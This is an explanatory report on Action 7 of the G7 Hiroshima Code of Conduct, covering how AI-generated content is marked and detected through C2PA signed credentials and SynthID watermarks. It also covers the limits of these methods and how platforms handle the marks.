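# Action 7 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: Marking and Identifying AI-Generated Content

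## What Action 7 asks developers to do

Action 7 asks developers to give people a way to find out that an AI system made a piece of content. It is one of eleven voluntary actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code of Conduct). The Code applies to organisations that build the most advanced AI systems, including models that generate text, images, sound and video. The leaders of the Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union published it on 30 October 2023.

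The Code of Conduct came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 leaders set up at their summit in Japan in May 2023. In their communiqué, excerpted in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), they instructed ministers only to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI. In their statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders called on developers to commit to the finished code and promised to review and update it as the technology changed. The code came with no list of signatories, as Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported the same day. The process has since expanded beyond the G7, and by March 2026 its Friends Group of supporting governments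 had 66 members, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

The preamble describes the Code of Conduct as voluntary guidance, open to universities, civil society and public bodies as well as companies. Organisations should follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", which means more effort where more harm is possible. The G7 also presented it as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". One such approach, the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The EU Code of Practice in that title is separate from the G7's Code of Conduct.

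### How the wording took shape

Much of Action 7 has a precursor in the eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the US government in July 2023, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the fifth, the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content. Provenance here means information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The same document includes a promise to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

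The G7 widened the scope. The G7 digital ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 lists disinformation among the main concerns about generative AI, and one of its ten possible principles is a single line about "watermarking or other techniques to enable users to identify AI-generated content". Neither the statement nor the final Action 7 specifies a medium, so Action 7 covers text. The techniques are weakest for text, which makes the later qualifications in the wording especially important.

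Those qualifications were added late. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, a consultation draft from October 2023, had most of the content of Action 7 but not the words "where technically feasible". The final text has them in the heading, and has "where appropriate and technically feasible" in the first sentence below it. The line on privacy also changed. In the draft, the watermark or provenance data was to name the service or model "without including user information". In the final version it "need not include user information", which is close to the White House wording. A developer could therefore embed a customer's account number in every image without going against the published Code of Conduct, though the draft would have ruled this out.

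Action 7 is broader than the American commitments but less firmly worded. The companies had limited their promise to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded the image generators people were already using. They also left out content that people can easily tell from reality, or that is meant to be recognisable as AI, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Action 7 has neither exception. However, the companies had said they "will" develop checking tools, while under Action 7 organisations "should also endeavor" to do so.

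### The techniques in plain words

The G7 left the choice of method open, with watermarking as its only named example. In practice there are about five options.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. Anyone with the right software can edit ordinary metadata. Signed metadata carries a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the signature no longer matches if somebody alters the metadata or the content it describes. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) caution that valid signed metadata does not prove the content true. How much to trust the metadata depends on how much one trusts the signer. The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

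A watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself. Software changes pixels, sound samples or word choices too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector checks for the pattern. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of such watermarks. Some watermarks also carry data, such as a model's name. Most of the methods proposed for text show only that a watermark is present, according to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST.

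Fingerprinting does not alter the content. The developer computes a short code from each output, stores it, and later compares the codes of unknown files against the stored ones. With logging, the service stores the outputs themselves and checks whether a given file closely matches any of them. NIST found little research on how well logs would scale or how they would affect privacy. The EU Code of Practice treats fingerprinting and logging as optional additions to metadata and watermarks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

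A visible label is a notice or logo that people can see, or an announcement that they can hear. People don't need software to read it, but they can easily crop it out or paste it onto a genuine photograph.

The remaining option, which needs no mark, is for analysts to look for traces that generation leaves in a file, either by eye or with a classifier that estimates how likely the file is to be synthetic. This does not always work, but it does not depend on the developer's cooperation. It is therefore peripheral to Action 7, which is mostly about what developers build into their own systems.

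### The clauses

The heading opens with the central request: "Develop and deploy reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible". The G7 did not define these terms, and usage varies. NIST reserves "content authentication" for showing that something is *not* synthetic. That meaning hardly fits here, because the next sentence applies the phrase to content made with an organisation's own AI system. Here it more naturally means checking that a claim about a file's origin is genuine and that the file has not changed since.

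The G7 also asks that provenance data include an identifier for the "service or model" that created the content, so a label reading only "made with AI" would not be enough. The October draft called for this identifier in "the watermark or provenance data", but the final text mentions only provenance data. A developer whose watermark carries no information beyond its presence could perhaps argue that the sentence does not apply. But if only one company's detector responds to the watermark, a positive result already points to that company.

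Action 7 also asks organisations to try to develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can send queries) that let users determine whether particular content came from "their advanced AI system". This covers only each developer's own output, so someone with a suspicious picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's tool after another. If one tool gives a negative result, a different company's model could still have made the picture.

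Under Action 7, organisations should collaborate and invest in research, "as appropriate", to advance the field. The October draft does not include this sentence.

The last paragraph of Action 7 is about labels. It encourages "labeling or disclaimers" so that people know "when they are interacting with an AI system". This wording describes a notice in a chat window or at the start of an automated phone call, but not a caption under a synthetic picture on a news feed. Each request in Action 7 is also weaker than the one before. Organisations "should" include an identifier, "should also endeavor" to build checking tools, and "are further encouraged" to use labels.

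Action 10 partly addresses the problem of separate tools. In it, the G7 encourages organisations to contribute to international technical standards, "including for watermarking", to work with standards bodies when they design provenance mechanisms, and in particular to work on interoperable standards that help users tell AI-generated content from other content. If developers used one shared format for their provenance records, a single program could read them all. Sharing is harder for hidden watermarks, because publishing what a detector needs can also help people remove or forge the mark. Action 10 only encourages these steps, so a developer can fully follow Action 7 with a system that nobody else can read.

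### What the wording leaves open

Action 7 asks for "reliable" mechanisms but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Any detector of hidden watermarks will sometimes miss a mark and sometimes report one that is not there, and how much error is acceptable depends heavily on use. If a detector wrongly flags one unmarked photograph in a thousand, a journalist who checks a handful of pictures a week will rarely notice, but a platform that checks ten million unmarked photographs will wrongly flag ten thousand of them. Both could call the detector reliable under the Code of Conduct. The G7 also set no standard for how much cropping, compression or paraphrasing a mark should survive.

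Developers decide for themselves what is feasible, and plain text shows how much discretion that gives them. Young and colleagues point out that signed metadata works for text only inside formats that can hold it, such as PDF files and Office documents. A paragraph pasted into an email can't carry it. Watermarks can survive pasting, but they are less dependable in short passages, and paraphrasing defeats them. When a question has only one sensible answer, the wording can hardly vary enough to hide a signal. A company that marks its images but not its chatbot's text can therefore claim to follow Action 7, and the claim would be hard to refute.

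The drafters also did not say how much AI involvement makes content "AI-generated", although Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. NIST's definition, by contrast, includes content that algorithms have "significantly altered". Under Action 7, a photograph with one face replaced might count, and so might one with an AI-sharpened background.

Action 7 sets no deadline, and no body is responsible for checking compliance. The G7 did promise in the preamble to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", and the OECD later built a questionnaire for this purpose, which organisations fill in themselves. The OECD (2026) launched the second version, now in use, in May.

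Action 7's widest gap may be at publication, which NIST places between creation and consumption in the life of synthetic content. The action covers creation through marks and consumption through checking tools, but it is not mainly addressed to the sites where people come across the content. A social network that strips metadata from every upload does not contravene Action 7 unless it also develops advanced AI, and even then the action concerns only the content its own system makes. Some legislators have since turned to the publication stage. Young and colleagues describe a California law that requires large platforms, from January 2027, to look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show it to users.

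### One picture, followed through the clauses

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An AI-generated picture of him under escort beside an aircraft spread around the world before any official photograph was released. SeeCheck's *The Arrest of Nicolas Maduro Accompanied by an AI-Generated Photograph* traced the picture to an X account known for AI content, whose owner later wrote that they had made it with AI.

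If the developer of the image tool had followed Action 7 in full, the tool would have produced a file with provenance data identifying the service or model, probably in a signed record, and a watermark in the pixels as a backup. Neither would have needed to reveal who typed the prompt. Part of this did happen. The picture carried a SynthID watermark, and a check by the news agency AFP found that Google's AI tools had generated or edited most or all of it. That result identifies the company's tools but not a particular model, which is arguably enough because the clause accepts "service or model".

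The checking tools also partly worked. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the picture through Google's reverse image search and saw the notice "made with Google AI", but only for certain versions. The copy that circulated most widely early on was surrounded by a news ticker and other graphics and looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes detection harder, according to *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network. The network got its SynthID result from a clearer version. Signed metadata would not have helped with the screen copy, because a photograph of a screen is a new file without the original's metadata.

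It also helped that the picture came from a Google tool and that the checkers thought to ask Google. They would not have had to guess which developer to ask if there had been a shared standard of the kind the G7 encourages in Action 10. If the model's developer had marked nothing, they would have had only visual clues, such as the aircraft's "impossible physics", which EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* mentions.

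The picture had already dominated feeds worldwide when members of the network exposed it as fake, hours before the White House released a real one. The label clause would have changed little, because it would have meant telling the person using the image tool that it was an AI system, which that person already knew. X decided whether to show its users a notice next to the picture, and those who saw none had to become suspicious on their own before a checking tool could help them.

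## Signed provenance records: the C2PA standard

A developer that wants to attach a service or model's name to a file, as Action 7 asks, can use the C2PA coalition's ready-made format. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, as C2PA announced at the time. By July 2026 it had more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The coalition calls its signed record a Content Credential, or a "manifest" in technical documents. Software usually stores the record inside the image, video, audio or document file it describes.

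### How software makes a credential

When somebody asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street, the generator's software first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the minimum for a new AI image is a "created" action with the time, the name of the generating software and a digitalSourceType field, which gives the type of source. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a model made the whole image without using existing media as a main input. Other values mark a photograph altered by a model, or a composite with at least one AI-generated part.

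The software can also record the coordinates of an altered area, such as one replaced face. This helps because the G7 did not specify how much AI involvement makes content "AI-generated". The credential can describe the involvement, and whoever displays it can decide how much is enough for that label.

Next, the software ties the assertions to the picture with a hash, a short code computed from data. With SHA2-256, one of the standard methods C2PA uses, the code is 256 bits long, however large the file. The same data always give the same code, but changing a single pixel changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different picture with the same code. The assertion that holds the picture's hash is called the "hard binding".

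The software then gathers the assertions into a claim, which includes a hash of each one, and signs the claim. A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. The signer computes the signature from the claim and the private key, which is kept secret. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the claim, but not to forge a new signature.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the credential also contains a certificate from an organisation known as a certificate authority, which vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. Secure websites use the same technology. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The signer is normally the maker of the software or device, not the person using it.

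A credential can stay valid after its certificate expires if the software gets a time stamp from an outside authority confirming that the credential existed at a given moment, while the certificate was still valid.

### What a valid credential proves

A verification program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. It checks the signature with the public key, then looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If everything matches, these checks establish who signed the file and that it has not changed since, apart from any parts the signer left out of the hash. A signer whose certificate comes from an unlisted authority can still produce an intact credential, but the program should not report that signer as trusted.

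None of this shows that the assertions are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. The signature was real, but it gave a synthetic picture the credentials of a photograph. Even an accurate camera record shows only that a camera took the picture, and the scene could have been staged.

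A missing credential is no evidence of a file's origin, because credentials are optional and easy to remove. C2PA's public explainer is slightly awkward on this point. Its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe", then advises against assuming anything from their presence or absence alone.

### One image in four versions

When the image of the flooded street first comes out of the generator, a checker reports that the developer's signature is valid, that the file is unchanged, and that the named software generated the image using AI.

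The user then opens the picture in an editor that supports the standard and brightens the sky by hand. The editor checks the existing credential, stores the result, and adds a second credential. The new credential has an "opened" action that points back to the first and an "edited" action marked as human work. The editor then hashes the new pixels and signs with its own key. A checker now reports the editor's maker as the latest signer and still shows AI generation in the history. However, it can't recheck the original pixels, because they are no longer in the file, so it has to rely on the editor's stored result.

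Next, the user crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard. If the program copies the old credential into the new file, the hash no longer matches, and a checker reports that the content has changed since signing. The checker can't distinguish a harmless crop from a body added to the water. If the program instead saves the file without the metadata, the checker finds no credential.

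Finally, somebody takes a screenshot, which creates a new file with no credential. A checker gives the same result for it as for a genuine photograph from an old camera. A hidden watermark in the pixels may survive the screenshot and link the image to a stored copy of the credential, but only if the developer added the watermark and kept the copy.

### Naming the model without the user

The minimum record for an AI image names the software that generated it, which satisfies the request in Action 7 for a "service or model" identifier. Developers can add an AI disclosure assertion with the model's name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight, but only the type of model is mandatory in that assertion. A credential may therefore name a product without identifying which of several models made the image.

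A developer can do all this without user information. C2PA left the identity of people and organisations out of its core specification, and a separate working group publishes an extension for those who want to add it. Personal data is more likely to leak through the prompt, which software can store in the credential with any reference images and the model's settings to record how the output was made. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and tells developers to obtain the author's consent before embedding them. If the prompt were embedded without consent, a parent who asked for a picture of a named child outside a named school would send both names along with the file. Action 7's final wording on user information would not prevent this.

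*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, raises broader concerns. Credentials can contain precise locations and details about a creator, and they can connect to commercial and government identity systems. Creators can redact only some of this information. The forum also quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, in which C2PA concedes that redacted information "may still be accessible" and that states might misuse the system. It adds that people who leave credentials off may find that others trust their work less.

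C2PA says that the system is opt-in and that it does not intend to create a second class of media without credentials. One of its model cases is a human rights organisation that redacts the identity of a person who filmed police violence before using the footage as evidence. But under *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, implementers are only "strongly encouraged" to let creators control what goes into the record. The forum's objection that products can override the privacy guidance is therefore fair. It applies more strongly to cameras than to image generators, whose output has no capture location to reveal.

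### Weaknesses in the checks

Concern for privacy also led to two of the security flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. The first is that C2PA made it optional for checkers to look for revoked certificates, which are certificates that an authority has cancelled after somebody stole or misused the key. Nikon revoked the certificate behind Horshack's image in November 2025. Months later, one approved checker still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

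The second involves the parts of a file that a signer may leave outside the hash, for example so that somebody can later remove a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves GPS data outside the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and an approved checker displayed the false location without a warning.

They also replaced time-stamps without detection. Credentials can fail even without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

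C2PA runs a conformance programme that approves products and lists them publicly. C2PA (2025) said the programme guarantees that products work together and gives confidence in their security. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

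For Action 7, these flaws are less serious than how easily credentials can be removed. Someone who wants to hide an image's AI origin can take a screenshot instead of forging anything. It is harder to dismiss the "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues warn of, which make authentic content look synthetic. For example, an attacker could use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, then cite the resulting credential as evidence that the photograph is fake.

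### Who attaches credentials

According to C2PA (2024), OpenAI began attaching credentials to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. It later extended them to its newer image generator and its Sora video tool. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had joined the list of conforming products. Google attaches credentials to images from Gemini, and its Pixel 10 Pro signs photographs. The Pixel credentials fall outside Action 7 because they document photographs taken by a camera rather than content generated by an AI system.

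Anthropic's Claude models attach credentials to files they generate in supported formats, such as PNG and JPEG. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents this as part of the company's commitments under the EU Code of Practice and does not mention the G7's Code of Conduct. It also says that a mark may mean only that Claude converted or proofread someone else's work.

Even companies that support the standard produce some files without credentials. The news site The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved the credential, but right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 the publication Indicator reported that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to carry credentials. Meta AI instead put an unsigned notice in a metadata field defined by the International Press Telecommunications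 Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry.

### What platforms do with them

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, have policies that describe finding AI content through signals that the generating tool embeds. Tests since autumn 2025 show that the platforms do this unreliably.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with one video made with Sora. Reporters confirmed that the video had a credential and posted it with default settings. All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube showed a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", and users had to open the video's description to see it. One video can't establish how often platforms fail, but the loss of the credential on all eight suggests that removal was routine.

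One reason for the loss is that platforms resize and compress uploads, which changes the data and breaks the hash even when the picture looks the same. A platform could attach a new credential that records the resizing, much as the editor did with the flooded street. Young and colleagues, whose employer Microsoft co-founded C2PA, recommend that platforms preserve the details and let users download them.

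Indicator tested labelling on a larger scale in its first audit, in autumn 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

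For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC explains that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies use C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's unsigned notices, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

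For the newest test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The 61% figure is higher than most of Indicator's, but the tests covered different tools and platforms, so the comparison alone does not show how much labelling improved. Because platforms strip the signals, a person who downloads a correctly labelled video may get a copy with no trace of its origin.

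Rijsbosch and colleagues also asked experts to annotate 500 public posts. The experts identified deepfakes in sensitive contexts such as elections and public health. Platforms had labelled only 33% of these deepfakes, which reached a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted realistic fakes made by any technique, including conventional editing software, so some of the unlabelled posts may never have carried a credential for a platform to read.

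## Hidden watermarks and the tools that detect them

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text itself, so it can remain when a platform strips a Content Credential. Google DeepMind announced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023 and later added audio, video and text. By May 2026, Google had used it to mark more than 100 billion images and videos, as Tarre reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

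### Marking pixels

For images, SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder marks a finished image by slightly changing its pixels, and a decoder estimates whether an image carries the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google trained the networks on images with everyday alterations, so the networks learned to rely on signals that survive such changes. The training also limited how different a marked image could look from the original.

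These aims conflict. A stronger signal is easier to detect but also easier to see, and a longer hidden message is harder to recover. Pixel art, black-and-white pictures and logos with a few flat colours are especially difficult to mark invisibly.

The encoder does not depend on the model that made the image, so Google can use the same watermark for all its image generators. A version for partner companies holds 136 bits of data, so it can carry an identifier as well as show that the image is marked.

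### Marking words

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which changes only this random pick.

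The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and tokens. It then uses the seed to give each possible next token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. Nobody can predict the scores without the key.

The software then runs a knockout tournament. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores, and the last remaining token goes into the text.

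Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Playing every match would take more than a billion candidates per token, so the software can instead calculate each token's chance of winning.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the language model. At each position, it rebuilds the seed from the four preceding tokens and looks up the scores of the token that follows. It then averages the scores across every position and every round. The average should be about 1/2 for unmarked text, because whoever wrote it did not choose words by their scores, and higher for marked text.

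The tournament need not make the writing worse. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", some seeds favour "warm" and others favour "cold", so the two words remain equally likely across all seeds. This holds when each match has exactly two competitors. Google can add competitors to strengthen the signal, but this reduces the quality of the text somewhat.

Google tested whether users noticed a difference by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. This is good evidence that the watermark does not harm quality. The researchers tested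 detection separately from the live test, on smaller, publicly available models.

### A one-round example

A simplified tournament shows how detection depends on length and predictability. Suppose there is one round with two candidates, and each distinct token scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose between, and the expected score is 1/2. If the tokens differ, the winner scores 0 only when both score 0, which has a chance of 1/4, so the expected score is 3/4. Let c be the chance that both draws produce the same token. The expected score is then:

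c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 3/4 − c/4

With c = 0.5, marked text should average 0.625, against 0.5 for unmarked text. Individual passages vary around these averages, and short ones vary more. For unmarked text of n tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√n. To limit false positives (unmarked passages that the detector wrongly flags) to 1%, the threshold has to be about 2.33 standard deviations above 0.5. The normal approximation, which treats the averages as following a bell curve, then gives these detection rates:

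| Chance of drawing the same token twice (c) | Length in tokens | Threshold | Expected score of marked text | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.582 | 0.625 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.664 | 0.625 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.582 | 0.525 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 89% |

At 50 tokens, a typical marked passage scores below the threshold, so the detector misses most marked passages of that length. At c = 0.9, the text is so predictable that a passage must be 25 times as long for the same detection rate. The real system gets more evidence from each token because it uses many rounds, but each round uses up some of the randomness, so later rounds add less.

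Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives everyday examples of text that leaves more or less room for a watermark. After "2 + 2 =", a model has only one sensible continuation. Code also leaves little choice, though its comments leave more. If Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original.

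Better models could make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger or more advanced models, which leaves less randomness for a watermark to use.

### What survives ordinary changes

Image watermarks have done very well in Google's own tests. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with the partner version of SynthID and applied 30 common alterations, including changes to colour, quality and geometry. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks. With every alteration at its most severe, it still found 99.72%, while the best competing method found 83%.

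The hidden data was more fragile. When the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, the detector still found 98% of the marks but read only 89% of the bits correctly. That is about 14 wrong bits in a 136-bit message before error correction. The detector may therefore still find SynthID in a damaged image after the identifier has become hard to read.

Copies in circulation can also be worse than those in the test, as the most popular version of the Maduro picture was.

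Text watermarks are much weaker. OpenAI released a text watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives OpenAI's results. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

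SynthID-Text's design helps explain why small edits can do so much damage. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only about 59% of positions keep all five original tokens (0.9⁵). If they replace 25%, about 24% do.

Paraphrasing changes most of these groups at once. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that after 59 texts with a detected SynthID watermark were paraphrased, the detector missed the watermark in 58 of them. This test is a poor guide to how well Google's production system works, because it used a version from an open research toolkit that had found only 20% of the marks before paraphrasing and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. The paper also cites a milder 2025 result, in which SynthID detection fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and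 23% after translation. Even those rates would make a negative result nearly worthless for text that somebody may have reworked.

All these figures concern changes that people might make for ordinary reasons. Researchers have also demonstrated deliberate removal and forgery of watermarks.

### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that other people can run the model on their own computers. SynthID-Text adds its watermark while software picks each token, and SynthID's image encoder adds one after the picture is finished. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls both steps and can leave the watermark out. Google has published its text watermarking code, which makes adding a watermark easier but still optional for the person running the model.

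Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, and suggest other methods, such as classifiers, for unmarked text. Young and colleagues also regard classifiers as the main defence against malicious use of open models. They speculate that Microsoft's image and video classifiers could be about 95% accurate on output from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image classifiers had a precision below 70% on difficult tests, meaning that more than three in ten of the images they flagged as synthetic were not. A developer of an open-weight model has some grounds for calling a durable mark technically infeasible under Action 7, but the exemption would cover some of the content that is hardest to trace.

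### Combining a watermark with a credential

Young and colleagues examined how watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints could work together. They assumed that a developer generates and signs the file on a secure cloud service, applies all three methods, and keeps a copy of each credential in a database. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after errors or attacks.

Only 20 combinations supported high confidence, and all of them fit one of two situations. In the first, the file still has a valid credential whose hash matches the content. In the second, the credential is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches the file. Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint was enough on its own.

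Requiring a matching hash greatly limits what the watermark can recover. If a website deletes the metadata but leaves the pixels unchanged, the checker can find the stored credential and confirm the match. If the website also compresses the picture, or somebody takes a screenshot, the hash no longer matches and confidence drops, even if the watermark is still readable. The watermark's main advantage is that it survives changes to the picture, but the results it gives after such changes are mostly ones that Young and colleagues consider low-confidence.

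They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that forensic investigators get access to the rest, partly because of the risk of reversal attacks. A tool that reads only the watermark might report a slightly edited photograph as AI-generated, while the full credential could show that the edit changed only one corner.

The study's standard is stricter than Action 7 requires. In the study, high confidence means that a file is an exact copy of what the developer signed, whereas Action 7 calls only for tools that help users determine whether a developer's system created the content. A watermark can help them determine this even after a file is compressed, provided the tool does not imply that AI made the whole picture.

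OpenAI now uses both methods for images, and its public tool reports either signal. OpenAI says the watermark preserves a signal when the metadata is lost, but does not mention using it to retrieve a stored credential, which Young and colleagues' second situation requires.

### Who uses SynthID, and who can check for it

OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among Google's other partners. Google's work with NVIDIA covers video from NVIDIA's Cosmos models.

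Anthropic describes Claude's text watermark as a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI chose textGrain. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU and to let API customers elsewhere opt in. Both companies say they added text watermarks because of the EU AI Act.

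Most of the public tools are for images, audio and video, while access to text detectors is restricted:

| Developer | Images, audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users can check all three in the Gemini app. In May 2026, Google also announced checks in Search and Gemini in Chrome. | The checks announced in May 2026 are for images, video and audio. |
| OpenAI | Anyone can check images and supported audio for OpenAI's marks. | Approved researchers and professional organisations can apply for access. |
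| Anthropic | Anyone can check supported files for Claude's Content Credentials. | The detector is in private preview for eligible organisations. |

By May 2026, people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times. Google also offered businesses a detection API, initially through trusted partners. The API covers media from Google's models and some other widely used systems. Organisations eligible for Anthropic's preview include regulators, news media, fact-checkers, educational organisations, and companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with EU law.

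Several companies use SynthID, but no single tool can yet check all the content that carries it. OpenAI launched its checker for OpenAI content only, though it said it aimed to support checks across companies. Anthropic uses a separate key, so another company's text detector cannot read Claude's watermark. A fact-checker who suspects that AI wrote a paragraph may therefore need to apply to several developers for access to their detectors.

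### Open detectors or secret ones

The main argument for restricting access to detectors is that someone who can query one freely may learn enough from its answers to defeat the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens a detector to the public. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how often people can query it.

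The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the provider with the secret key can run its test, so nobody else can confirm the result. This makes results harder to challenge: a student whose essay tested positive for Claude's watermark, for example, could not get a second opinion from another laboratory. Google has released its text watermarking code, and an OpenAI researcher has said textGrain will follow, but outsiders would still need a company's key to read its marks.

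Google and OpenAI have found a workable compromise for images, in which the public can submit a file and see the result while the company keeps control of the detector. Journalists can check a picture quickly this way, although they still have to trust the company that may have generated it.

For text, errors justify caution at least as much as security concerns do. At a 1% false-positive rate, a university would wrongly flag about one in a hundred essays that students had written themselves, and it would also miss many AI-generated essays that students had reworded. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first.

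Gowal and colleagues think that putting cryptographic signatures inside watermarks, similar to those in Content Credentials, might open checking to the public, but they expect this to need watermarks that hold more data than current ones.

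## How companies report on Action 7

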